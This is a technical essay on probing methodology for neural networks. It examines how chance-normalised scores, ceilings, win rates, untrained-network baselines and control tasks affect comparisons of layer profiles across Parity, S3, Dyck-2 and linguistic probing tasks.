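Jiang's comparison of three formal tasks illustrates what normalised scores can and cannot show. The tasks are Parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even, two classes), S3 (the order of three objects, six classes) and Dyck-2 (nesting depth with two types of bracket, eleven classes). For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two recurrent networks (an LSTM and a GRU), Mamba and Mamba-2 on 50,000 sequences of 40 symbols. Each architecture had four layers and was trained with four random seeds. At each layer, Jiang fitted one logistic-regression probe across all positions and tested it on whole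 held-out sequences.

The profiles differed between tasks. On Parity and S3, Mamba and most of the recurrent networks had low scores until the last layer, while the transformer's scores built up over depth. On Dyck-2, the transformer was near the maximum at the first layer, and the others took a layer or two to get there. Jiang calls this a reversal. An obvious objection is that raw accuracies with floors of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.09 are not comparable, so the pattern might come from the number of classes and the capacity of the probes. Jiang therefore normalised all the scores with c = 1/K. These are the means over four seeds for four of the five architectures:

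| Task | Architecture | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.106 | 0.394 | 0.659 | 0.999 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.107 | 0.211 | 0.454 | 0.997 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.203 | 1.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.428 | 0.516 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| S3 | Transformer | 0.181 | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.913 |
| S3 | Mamba | 0.166 | 0.303 | 0.555 | 0.996 |
| S3 | LSTM | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.263 | 1.000 |
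| S3 | GRU | 0.243 | 0.308 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 | Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Dyck-2 | GRU | 0.942 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The LSTM's layer 0 scores convert back to raw accuracies of 0.55 on Parity, 0.28 on S3 and 0.76 on Dyck-2. Parity's raw accuracy is about twice that of S3, but S3 scores slightly higher after normalisation. The same reversal occurs for every architecture except the GRU. Normalisation also widens the LSTM's gap between Parity and Dyck-2 from 0.21 to 0.63. Parity's high guessing rate had hidden much of this difference, so the number of classes does not explain why Dyck-2 is readable earlier. Normalisation does not address probe capacity, the other half of the objection. Jiang's shuffled-label controls do, since they scored about the same at every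 layer.

Jiang concludes that the reversal survives as an average effect, but "reversal" overstates it. The transformer scores higher than Mamba and the LSTM both at layer 2 on Parity and at layer 0 on Dyck-2, so it does not change places with either between the two tasks. Normalising could not have affected this, because each comparison is within a single task. The larger contrast is between tasks. In Jiang's summary, every kind of network comes within half a percentage point of its best accuracy at layer 3 on Parity and S3, but at layers 0 to 2 on Dyck-2.

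Some of the averages also combine very different networks. At layer 2 on Parity, the transformer's four seeds ranged from 0.266 to 0.951, so some built up the label gradually and others produced it almost entirely in the last layer. The GRU's average of 0.428 at layer 0 comes from one seed that scored 1.0 and three that scored between 0.21 and 0.25. On Dyck-2, the GRU was closer to the transformer than to the LSTM, so Jiang concludes that whether a network uses recurrence or attention does not by itself determine its profile.

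A later experiment compared tasks with the same number of classes, c. Jiang trained Mamba networks either to keep a running total modulo 2, 3 or 4, or to report which of 2, 3 or 4 types of bracket was the last one still open. With two classes, the area under the chance-normalised profile was 0.326 for the running total and 0.689 for the brackets. The areas were 0.236 and 0.696 with three classes, and 0.242 and 0.717 with four. Because c is the same within each pair, normalising the scores cannot change which task has the larger area. The transformers did not learn the running totals well enough for the same comparison.

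Jiang also wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training any networks on them, to test whether the type of task predicts the profile. Each prediction failed for the transformer, for Mamba or for both, and Jiang dropped the claim.

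## Whether normalisation distorts comparisons between tasks

At layer 2 of Mamba-2, Jiang's probes had chance-normalised scores of 0.431 on Parity and 0.442 on S3. The raw accuracies were 0.72 and 0.54, but blind guessing is right half the time on Parity and a sixth of the time on S3. A reader might conclude from the normalised scores that a linear probe recovers the two properties about equally well at this depth.

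Normalised scores can be compared between tasks only if a score of 0 means that the probe gets no information from the trained network, a score of 1 is reachable, and equal steps between 0 and 1 represent equal amounts of information. All three conditions can fail, and to different degrees on different tasks. *On the data requirements of probing*, which recommends dataset sizes for comparing probes, leaves comparisons between tasks as an open problem.

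### Scoring above 0 without a trained network

A probe can sometimes predict a label from simple features of the input, such as how often each symbol has occurred. It then scores above 0 even if the network learned nothing about the property during training.

Jiang measured this effect on strings with two types of bracket. After a closing bracket, the probe predicted the type of the innermost bracket still open, so chance was 0.5. The test covered only cases where that bracket had opened at least eight tokens earlier, to rule out easy answers. Probes given only the current token or only its position scored 0.50. However, a probe given only the count of each token so far scored 0.755, a normalised score of 0.51, without any network. A layer that only counted tokens could produce the same score.

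On a second test set, with items matched on these counts and on the last four tokens, the count probe fell to exactly 0.5. On this set, layer 2 probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.96 on transformers that had learned to predict the bracket type and 0.54 on transformers that had learned to predict nesting depth. The normalised scores are 0.92 and 0.09. The inputs, positions and probed label were the same for both groups, so the gap must come from what the networks had learned. On the unmatched items, there was no way to tell how much of a score of 0.51 came from learning.

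Counting also affects the Dyck-2 task. Nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far, and Jiang notes that this makes it easy to read from any layer that forms those counts. A linear probe with only the two counts as input could in principle score 1. On Parity, the number of ones would hardly help a linear probe, because the label flips with every additional one and a linear two-class probe can only split the counts at a single point. The transformer's first layer scored 0.993 on Dyck-2 and 0.106 on Parity. Much of that difference may come from how the two labels relate to the input. Chance normalisation does not correct for this, and doing so requires a stronger baseline than chance.

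The premise can also fail in the other direction, because a probe can score 0 and still distinguish the classes to some extent. A probe that correctly labels 84 singulars and 6 plurals on the 90/10 test set is no more accurate than always answering "singular", but its balanced accuracy is 0.77.

### Ceilings below 1

Suppose probes on two balanced two-class tasks both have an accuracy of 0.85. The highest reachable accuracy is 1.0 on the first task but 0.9 on the second, because one in ten of its test labels is wrong. Chance normalisation gives both tasks a score of (0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70. If each task's ceiling replaces the 1 in the denominator, the first task still scores 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, but the second scores 0.35/0.40 = 0.875.

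If the label errors are random, 0.875 is the better figure. Let x be the share of items on which the probe is right about the actual property. The probe matches a correct label on 0.9x of the items and a wrong label on 0.1(1 − x), where it makes the same mistake as the annotator. Setting the sum to 0.85 gives x = 0.9375, which is 0.875 after chance-normalising. The calculation fails if annotators make systematic mistakes, because a probe can learn those and exceed the supposed ceiling.

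A fixed pass mark has the same weakness. Altabaa and colleagues use a mark of 0.90, which is reasonable for their tasks because a program generates the inputs and exact labels. On the two-class task with one wrong label in ten, however, the highest expected score is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.80, so even a probe that recovered the property perfectly would probably fail.

Researchers rarely know the ceiling of a probing dataset, and the usual substitutes, such as human accuracy, have problems. In the tests of text-and-image models by Li and colleagues, human accuracy ranged from 71.9% on hierarchical relations to 92.0% on perspective-taking. OpenAI's o1 scored about 75.5% on both hierarchical relations and intuitive physics, 4 points above the human score for the first and 16 points below it for the second. The same accuracy can therefore mean different things on different tasks. But human accuracy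 is not a true ceiling, because a model can exceed it, as o1 did on hierarchical relations.

Another substitute is the best score that any probe has reached. This is safe only if that score is taken from a wide enough range of networks. On S3, the last layer of Jiang's transformer had a normalised score of 0.913, while the LSTM and the GRU reached 1.000. The labels are exact and other networks reach the maximum, so the transformer's shortfall is real. Scaling the transformer's scores to its own best layer would raise the 0.913 to 1 and hide the shortfall.

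### Equal scores with different amounts of information

In an invented task, four equally common labels combine the tense of a sentence (past or present) with the number of its subject (singular or plural). One probe always finds the tense but can only guess the number. It is right half the time, so its normalised score is (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3. Identifying one of four equally likely labels takes two bits of information, and the tense supplies one of them, so the probe scores 1/3 even though it has half the information.

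Another probe identifies the complete label for a third of the sentences and picks one of the four labels at random for the rest. Its accuracy is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4), which is again 0.50, so its score is also 1/3. It supplies at most two thirds of a bit per sentence, and only if its output shows which labels were picked at random. If researchers see only the chosen labels, it supplies about 0.2 bits per sentence.

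The next table shows what happens to both probes if the researcher merges the four labels into two and leaves the probes' knowledge unchanged.

| Labels | Chance | Finds the tense: accuracy / score | Knows a third: accuracy / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense and number | 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Tense only | 0.50 | 1.00 / 1 | 0.67 / 0.33 |
| Number only | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.33 |

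The tense probe scores anything from 0 to 1 depending on how the researcher groups the labels. The other probe scores 0.33 every time because it exactly fits the guessing model behind the formula, in which a probe has either full information about the answer or none. Scores are comparable across label sets to the extent that real probes fit that model.

A probe that confuses the sounds "p" and "t" makes a mistake in a phone task but not in a voicing task, because both sounds are voiceless. Scoring on finer-grained tasks gives no credit for such partial knowledge. If two tasks differ in how finely they divide the same property, the one with more classes will therefore tend to have the lower normalised score, even though the formula is meant to correct for the number of classes.

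The Mamba-2 scores can be converted to bits in the same way, although the result is only a rough estimate from average accuracies and is not Jiang's. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the Parity probe supplies about 0.14 of the 1 bit in each label (14%), and the S3 probe supplies about 0.51 of 2.58 bits (20%). The two scores of about 0.44 therefore represent different amounts of information, both in bits and as a share of the total. The difference would be larger if the S3 errors were concentrated in certain wrong classes.

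The number of classes can also change the shape of a layer profile. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) varied the number of classes in a word-classification task by changing N, the minimum number of examples a word needed to be included. Lowering N added classes, most of them rare. With many classes, the estimated information followed a curve across layers, and the bend gradually disappeared as the number of classes fell. If accuracy behaves similarly, normalising can't undo the change, whatever chance level c is chosen, because a fixed c never alters the order of the layers within a task.

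### Averaging over tasks

Researchers also average scores over tasks, for example to find the layer at which a whole set of properties is easiest to read. Normalising first changes how much each task counts. For T tasks, the mean normalised score is

(1/T) · Σ (a_t − c_t)/(1 − c_t),

where a_t and c_t are the accuracy and the chance level on task t. A gain in accuracy on task t therefore raises the mean in proportion to 1/(1 − c_t), which is 2 for two balanced classes and 1.1 for eleven. This can change which layer comes out best, as in the following invented case.

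| | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Eleven classes, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 | +0.08 |
| Raw mean | 0.65 | 0.66 | +0.01 |
| Two classes, normalised | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Eleven classes, normalised | 0.450 | 0.538 | +0.088 |
| Normalised mean | 0.525 | 0.509 | −0.016 |

The two-class probe's accuracy falls by 6 points from layer 6 to layer 12, while the eleven-class probe's rises by 8. The raw mean weights these points equally, so it is higher at layer 12. Normalising changes the fall to 12 points and the rise to 8.8, so the normalised mean is higher at layer 6.

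Raw and normalised means weight tasks differently, and neither weighting is neutral. Accuracy can rise 50 points above guessing on a two-class task and 91 points on an eleven-class task, so tasks with many classes have more influence on a raw mean. Normalising gives both tasks the same range, which makes the normalised mean suitable for measuring how completely the probes recover each property. The raw mean more directly measures how many labels the probes get right.

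A single skewed dataset can also dominate the normalised mean. If chance is defined as the accuracy of the best constant answer, normalisation multiplies score differences on a 90/10 test set by 10, so a one-point gain there outweighs a nine-point loss on the eleven-class task. With balanced accuracy, the factor is 2 for any two-class dataset, however skewed, although recall measured on ten plurals is still noisy.

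### Ranks and win rates

Ranking layers avoids having to choose a chance level. A researcher can rank the layers within each task and average the ranks, or calculate a win rate, the share of tasks on which one layer beats another. Both give the same result for raw and normalised scores as long as c is fixed within each task. In the example above, each layer wins one task, so they tie.

Ranks ignore the size of a difference. A layer that is 0.1 points ahead on nine tasks and 20 points behind on the tenth has a win rate of 90%. *The Reference Matters* (2026) addresses this by reporting median and minimum accuracy alongside the win rate. It compares a new method with an older one, both of which make predictions from the weights of a single layer rather than from activations. The win rate is the share of layers at which the new method is more accurate, while the median and minimum across all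 the layers compared describe typical and worst-case performance. On all four architectures, the new method also had the higher median and minimum, so its advantage did not consist only of many small wins.

*Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* combines 208 probing datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena, grouped into morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues train linear probes on the last-layer activations of each of 59 language models, using five random seeds. They score classification tasks by macro-F1 and tasks with numerical labels by Pearson correlation, without normalising either against chance. They average these scores to compare the five types of phenomena, and rank the models by mean winning rate, which measures how often a model beats the others.

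Waldis and colleagues conclude from the averages and two other measures that language models encode morphology and syntax strongly and the other three types less well. But scores also vary with the number of labels. Datasets with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, cluster around 0.3, while two-class datasets score between 0.6 and 0.9. A type's average therefore depends partly on how many two-class datasets it contains. It also depends on how researchers classify the phenomena. Waldis and colleagues follow an earlier study in counting the tense of the main clause as semantics, but mention that a differently designed test of tense could count as syntax.

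Guessing does not seem to explain the whole gap between two-class and many-label datasets. For models with up to 200 million parameters, Waldis and colleagues also report selectivity, the score on the real labels minus the score on randomly assigned ones. It is around 0.2 to 0.5 for the two-class datasets and 0.1 to 0.4 for the many-label ones. Subtraction makes the gap look small because it ignores that the two-class probes have less room to improve. Their scores and selectivity imply about 0.4 on random labels, so they could gain at most 0.6, and they gain roughly 30 to 80% of that. The many-label probes score nearer to 0 on random labels and gain perhaps 10 to 40% of what they could. By this estimate, which is not in the paper, linear probes recover the two-class properties more completely. It is unclear, as it was for tense and number, whether this is because of the properties or because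 the labels are coarser.

Some datasets are hard for every model, which Waldis and colleagues attribute to small samples or complex phenomena. A reader cannot tell from the scores alone which of these is the cause, or rule out that the highest achievable score is low. Whatever the cause, a low score lowers the type's average.

The model ranking is safer, because it compares models within one dataset, where they all have the same number of labels and the same ceiling. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that read a text in both directions had a mean winning rate of 52%, against 21% for those that read only from left to right. Differences in guessing rates cannot have caused this gap. The choice of layer could have contributed, because Waldis and colleagues probed only the last layer, which may not be the most readable one in either group. They list this as a limitation.

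However, a winning rate ranks a model against its competitors and doesn't measure how much information it contains. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the winning rate of one model, UL2, by 41% on morphology. If many competitors have similar scores, a small improvement in F1 could produce this increase. Winning rates also cannot show which types of phenomena are easier to read, because the average over all models is 50% for every type, apart from ties. Waldis and colleagues observe that small models start with higher winning rates on semantics, reasoning and discourse than on morphology and syntax. This could simply be because models' scores differ less on those types, so noise affects the outcome of more comparisons and pulls weak models' winning rates up towards 50%.

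The choice of competitors can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five datasets, so their winning rates are 60% and 40%. A third model, C, is then added, and it comes last on the three datasets that A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's winning rate stays at 60%, since it beats both competitors on three datasets and neither on the other two. B's rises to 70%, since it beats C on all five datasets and A on two. B now ranks above A, although neither model's scores have changed. Adding a model can also reverse a ranking based on mean ranks, but not one based on mean scores.

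### Claims that normalised scores support

These problems don't justify going back to raw accuracy, which relies on the same assumptions about ceilings and equal steps. Raw accuracy also has no common zero point, which is why Altabaa and colleagues normalise. For Mamba-2, raw accuracy is 0.72 on Parity and 0.54 on S3, which makes Parity look much more readable. The normalised scores are almost equal, and the estimated share of the label information is somewhat higher for S3. Normalising therefore corrects most, but not all, of the error in this case.

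The safest claim is that, at layer 2 of Mamba-2, probes made 43% fewer errors than blind guessing on Parity and 44% fewer on S3. Calling the two tasks "equally readable" would also require evidence about surface cues, ceilings and the pattern of errors on both. The difference of 0.01 is too small to rank the tasks, since the standard deviations over four seeds were 0.081 and 0.027.

Large differences support stronger conclusions. At layer 0 of Jiang's LSTM, for example, scores were 0.10 on Parity and 0.73 on Dyck-2. Guessing rates cannot explain this gap, and neither can ceilings, because the labels are exact and the LSTM's last layer reached 1.000 on both tasks. We can therefore say that a linear probe recovers nesting depth more completely than parity at this layer. The gap does not show that training made depth more readable, since bracket counts alone could produce the Dyck-2 score.

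Normalising does not change the order of layers within one task, or the order of two tasks with equal numbers of balanced classes. Even these comparisons have to state the label set, because the tense probe would score 1 on one grouping of its labels and 0 on another. Probe results also depend on the network's training target, as the bracket-type probes showed, and Jiang recommends reporting the target with every layer profile.

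## Baselines stronger than chance

A probe can beat chance even if the network learned nothing useful in training, because activations almost always retain some information about the input, and the input alone is often enough to partly predict the label. For example, a part-of-speech probe that can only recognise "the" and "of" does better than chance.

*Probing via Prompting* shows how large this effect can be. It reports the accuracy of linear probes on the last layer of a trained GPT-2 and of a GPT-2 with random weights. The table compares these accuracies (in percent) with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Error reduction is the share of a baseline's errors that the probe removes, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy on the trained network and b is the accuracy of the baseline. This is the chance-normalised score with b in place of c. The error reductions were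 calculated from the paper's accuracies and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Task | Most common answer | Untrained GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 | Error reduction against the most common answer | Error reduction against untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.58 | 38.84 | 89.56 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Phrase type | 35.66 | 42.67 | 71.32 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Named entities | 15.91 | 29.81 | 87.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
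| Semantic roles | 33.36 | 47.99 | 77.43 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Coreference | 78.33 | 78.33 | 81.21 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

On every task except coreference, a probe on the untrained network beats always guessing the most common answer, by 7 to 26 points. Using the untrained network as the baseline instead lowers the baseline-adjusted score by about 0.10 for semantic roles but only 0.03 for named entities, so the choice of baseline also affects comparisons between tasks.

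### Surface features

A surface baseline is a classifier that uses only simple properties of the input, such as word counts, and none of the network's activations. If it scores as high as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the network computed anything beyond those properties. Jiang's classifier for bracket types, which reached 0.755 from token counts alone, is an example.

A weak text classifier makes any probe look good, so it helps to try several. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses three: one that counts words, one that counts short word sequences, and one that works on sentence embeddings from E5, a separate model. The probes, on Llama 3.1 8B, classified user requests by the capabilities they require, along three axes called Source, Transformation and World Effect. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right about the targeted axis 79.09% of the time,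 against about 62% for each text classifier. They got all three axes right for 60.45% of requests, against at most 38.64% for the text classifiers. Compared with the best text classifier, the probes reduced the error rate by 45% on the targeted axis and 36% on all three together. However, misleading wording is especially hard on classifiers that use only the wording, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

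The network's output can also provide a baseline that takes little compute. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), probes predicted which families of physics problems expose a language model's sensitivity to shortcuts. They easily beat a language model acting as judge (AUROC 0.480) and a classifier of the model's written reasoning (0.599). But a baseline fitted to entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, reached 0.727, which is 0.033 below the probe. With 135 families, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so the data do not show that the probe is better. A model combining the non-activation predictors scored 0.705, lower than entropy alone, so adding features to a baseline does not always make it stronger when data are scarce.

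### The embedding layer

In a text model, the embedding layer gives each token a vector that does not depend on the surrounding words. A probe on these vectors measures how much of a label follows from the word alone, and the gain at a later layer measures what context and further processing add in readable form. (Comparing each layer with the one before it instead shows where in the stack the gain arises.)

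The input-layer baseline can be very high or close to 0. Jiang's probes for open brackets in Python code were already so accurate at the input layer that later layers added little. The phone probe on Gemma-4-12B scored close to 0 at the embedding, so nearly all of the readable information appeared in later layers.

Embeddings are also trained, so they can already place nouns near other nouns, and subtracting the embedding layer's score removes that knowledge from the result. A small gain over the embedding layer therefore means that the later layers add little, but training may still have taught the network a lot. Belinkov notes that some researchers use word vectors from a separate model as the baseline. The two models' training data then usually differ as well.

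### Untrained networks

Researchers can measure what training contributed by keeping the architecture, replacing the weights with random ones and fitting a new probe to the resulting activations. Random layers transform the input but rarely erase the information in it. Similar inputs still tend to produce similar vectors, and the probe can learn which vectors go with which label.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper tests 300 sentences from film reviews on BERT, a language model, with randomly initialised weights. A simple probe on the activations, averaged over each sentence, predicts whether the review is positive with better than chance accuracy, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper therefore proposes random networks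 as the null hypothesis, so that a probing result counts only if it exceeds what the same analysis finds on random weights. It reports that this test removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block to test where the information appeared, or use a partly trained network to test when it appeared.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives figures for three recent language models, although it looks for features in individual activation dimensions instead of training probes. The trained networks scored 0.76 to 0.84, and the same architectures with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.50 is chance. The untrained networks thus reproduced 36% to 52% of the trained networks' advantage over chance. The paper attributes this to tokens with similar embeddings, which remain similar after passing through random weights. It used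 a single random seed, so the figures do not show how much the baseline varies between seeds.

An untrained network can score higher than a trained one, so it is not always a lower bound. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) compares trained and untrained image networks, using two methods that decode the correct class from a layer. The trained networks scored higher when few training labels were wrong, but when 80% were corrupted, one of the methods did better on untrained networks in three of the network and dataset combinations. Error reduction relative to the untrained network is negative in those cases, which reflects the effect of training and does not necessarily mean the probe is faulty.

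A single baseline cannot rule out every explanation. For tasks such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a prompt, *Learning to Read Out* compares its probes with three others. A probe on the network before training shows how much can be decoded with random weights, and a probe on the prompt's tokens shows how well surface features alone predict the answer. A probe on random numbers should score at chance on held-out items unless something is wrong with the procedure.

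### Control tasks

A probe can also do part of the work itself. If the activations only identify the word, a probe with enough weights can learn from its training data that "walk" is usually a verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this capacity. They probed ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers, for the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English. The procedure has four steps:

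1. Draw one random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary. Common tags are drawn more often, so that the label frequencies stay similar.
2. Relabel every occurrence of the word with that tag, in the training and the test data, whatever the context.
3. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with the new labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the probe for the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

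If "dog" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus is labelled an adverb. Grammatical information in the activations does not help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Even a probe that memorises perfectly can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data, so the ceiling is the share of test tokens whose word occurs there, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

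Shuffling labels item by item does not measure memorisation in this way, because nothing a probe learns about one item applies to the others. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe for a model's final answer had 87.98% accuracy with real labels and 28.24% with random ones, which was no better than chance. Jiang also reports "selectivity", but shuffles labels between whole sequences, so that control measures how well a probe can predict labels from position.

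These four probes come from Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo. The error reductions in this table and the next are not from their paper, and use control accuracy as the baseline b.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 0.92 |
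| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 0.86 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. The larger probe with a hidden layer is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on these tags, but 21.6 points better at learning arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its small gain on the real tags may come from its greater capacity. Using far fewer hidden units made the hidden-layer probes more selective, but dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by switching off random inputs during training, did not do so reliably.

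Restricting the rank of the linear probe raised selectivity by 7 points on the same activations. Selectivity scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the probes and their settings match.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. Hewitt and Liang's second task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically. For the control, they assigned each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer had 92.3% accuracy on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The three rules were easier to learn than English grammar, so this result does not show that ELMo lacks syntactic information.

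### The two layers of ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to revisit an earlier finding that part of speech is easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. They also probed a version of ELMo that kept its word embeddings but processed them with randomly weighted recurrent layers.

| Probe | Activations | Accuracy (%) | Control (%) | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
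| Linear | Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 0.85 |
| Linear | Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Linear | Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | Untrained | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| One hidden layer | Layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| One hidden layer | Layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 | 0.75 |

Layer 1 is slightly more accurate, but layer 2 is more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which is closer to the embeddings, so the probe can rely more on remembering each word's usual tag. Layer 2 is also 10.8 points more selective than the untrained network. Their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, so comparing accuracy alone could suggest that training added almost nothing.

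With the linear probe, layer 2 scores higher than layer 1 by subtraction but not by division, because both layers remove about 90% of the control errors. The untrained network scores lower by either formula, with 0.85 against 0.90 by division. With the hidden-layer probe, layer 2 scores higher than layer 1 by either formula.

Neither formula isolates what a layer encodes. With subtraction, layer 2 can reach a higher selectivity, because its control accuracy of 65.2% allows up to 34.8, while a control accuracy of 71.2% allows only 28.8. Division doesn't correct for this, because control accuracy isn't the score a memorising probe would get on the real tags. Real tags can be easier to memorise than random ones, since words with similar endings often share a tag, or harder, since a word like "walk" has more than one.

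Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for all probes on both tasks, but their table has an exception. On grammatical dependencies, a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. Layer 1's lead is clearer in the error reductions, which are 0.39 and 0.29.

### Whether the control measures the probe

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe itself could learn it. *Probing via Prompting* objects that control accuracy also depends on the activations. If it depended only on the probe, it should stay the same when the network's weights are random. Randomizing GPT-2's weights lowered control accuracy from 48.75% to 35.76% for a linear probe, from 69.58% to 45.71% for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 74.48% to 7.66% for the paper's own method, which trains a prefix to the input and reads the label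 from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

As a result, the methods rank differently under the two baselines. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the hidden-layer probe and 40.8 for the linear probe. But it has the largest gain over an untrained network, at 81 points, compared with 51 for the linear probe and 46 for the hidden-layer probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain the ELMo result by saying that some layers make memorisation easier than others, which treats control accuracy as a property of the probe and the activations together. On this reading, the GPT-2 result is expected, but a difference in selectivity between layers is also more limited as evidence. From layer 1 to layer 2 of ELMo, the linear probe's accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.6 points and its control accuracy fell by 6.0. Selectivity therefore rose by 5.4 points only because control accuracy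 fell. This supports the claim that the probe relies less on word identity at layer 2, but not that layer 2 contains more grammatical information.

Control accuracy was higher with random weights than with trained ones in ELMo, but lower in GPT-2. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, which make words easy to identify, whereas the GPT-2 experiment reset all the weights. A score for an untrained network is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were random.

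Control tasks are also difficult to apply beyond single words. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to construct them for properties of whole sentences. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, faced this problem when probing seven language models for three properties. They used selectivity for parts of speech. For names, which can span several words, they subtracted the F1 score of the same architecture with random weights. For news topics, they plotted raw accuracy beside that of an untrained recurrent network.

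They conclude that word-level information is concentrated in the middle and later layers, while topic information is spread over all of them. Some of that contrast could come from the baselines. Selectivity is low wherever words are easy to memorise, which may be the case in early layers, and this would make the part-of-speech curve steeper. The topic curve is compared with a single reference score, which cannot change its shape. Plotting raw accuracy for all three properties would help to show how much of the contrast comes from the baselines.

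### Error reduction for numerical labels

Error reduction also works for probes that predict numbers. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from language models' representations of their names. As a control, they permuted the target values at random, retrained the probe and averaged the error over ten repetitions. Their score is

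1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than the baseline. With a linear probe, the large version of BERT scored 0.555 on city coordinates. Word2Vec, an older model with a fixed vector for each word, scored 0.498, more than the smaller BERT (0.454) and GPT-2 (0.364). All of these models seem to encode some geography when compared with the permuted control, but most show no advantage over fixed word vectors. However, Word2Vec had a much larger training corpus than BERT.

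The score depends on how researchers measure error. Liétard and colleagues used the average distance in kilometres for coordinates and the mean squared error for population. For cities, large BERT's linear probes scored 0.555 on coordinates and 0.55 on population. But halving every error reduces the average distance by 50% and the mean squared error by 75%. Using the root mean squared error instead would lower the population score to about 0.33, so the two results are less similar than they look.

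A poor control can also inflate the score. On country populations, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of any model with a linear probe, 0.372, even though its error on the real task was the largest, because its control error was larger still. Word2Vec scored −0.242 on the same task, meaning that the probe's squared error was 24% higher with the real populations than with permuted ones. One way to avoid this inflation is to use a baseline that does not depend on the representation, such as always predicting the average of the training values.

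### Controls for position and nuisance features

A control task can assign random labels to units other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* assigns one random label to each position in a model's written reasoning. The real task is to predict whether copying an activation from that reasoning into a second run, in which the model must answer at once, will produce the correct answer. Copying from early positions succeeds more often than copying from late ones, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position.

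A probe can learn the control's random labels only by recognising positions. Selectivity is the AUROC of the real probe minus that of the control probe. Averaged over 25 tasks, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.836 with real labels and 0.615 with the control, a selectivity of 0.221. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.197. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves each position's success rate. Its AUROCs were lower, at 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, so the probes gained less from the positions' actual success rates than from memorising random labels.

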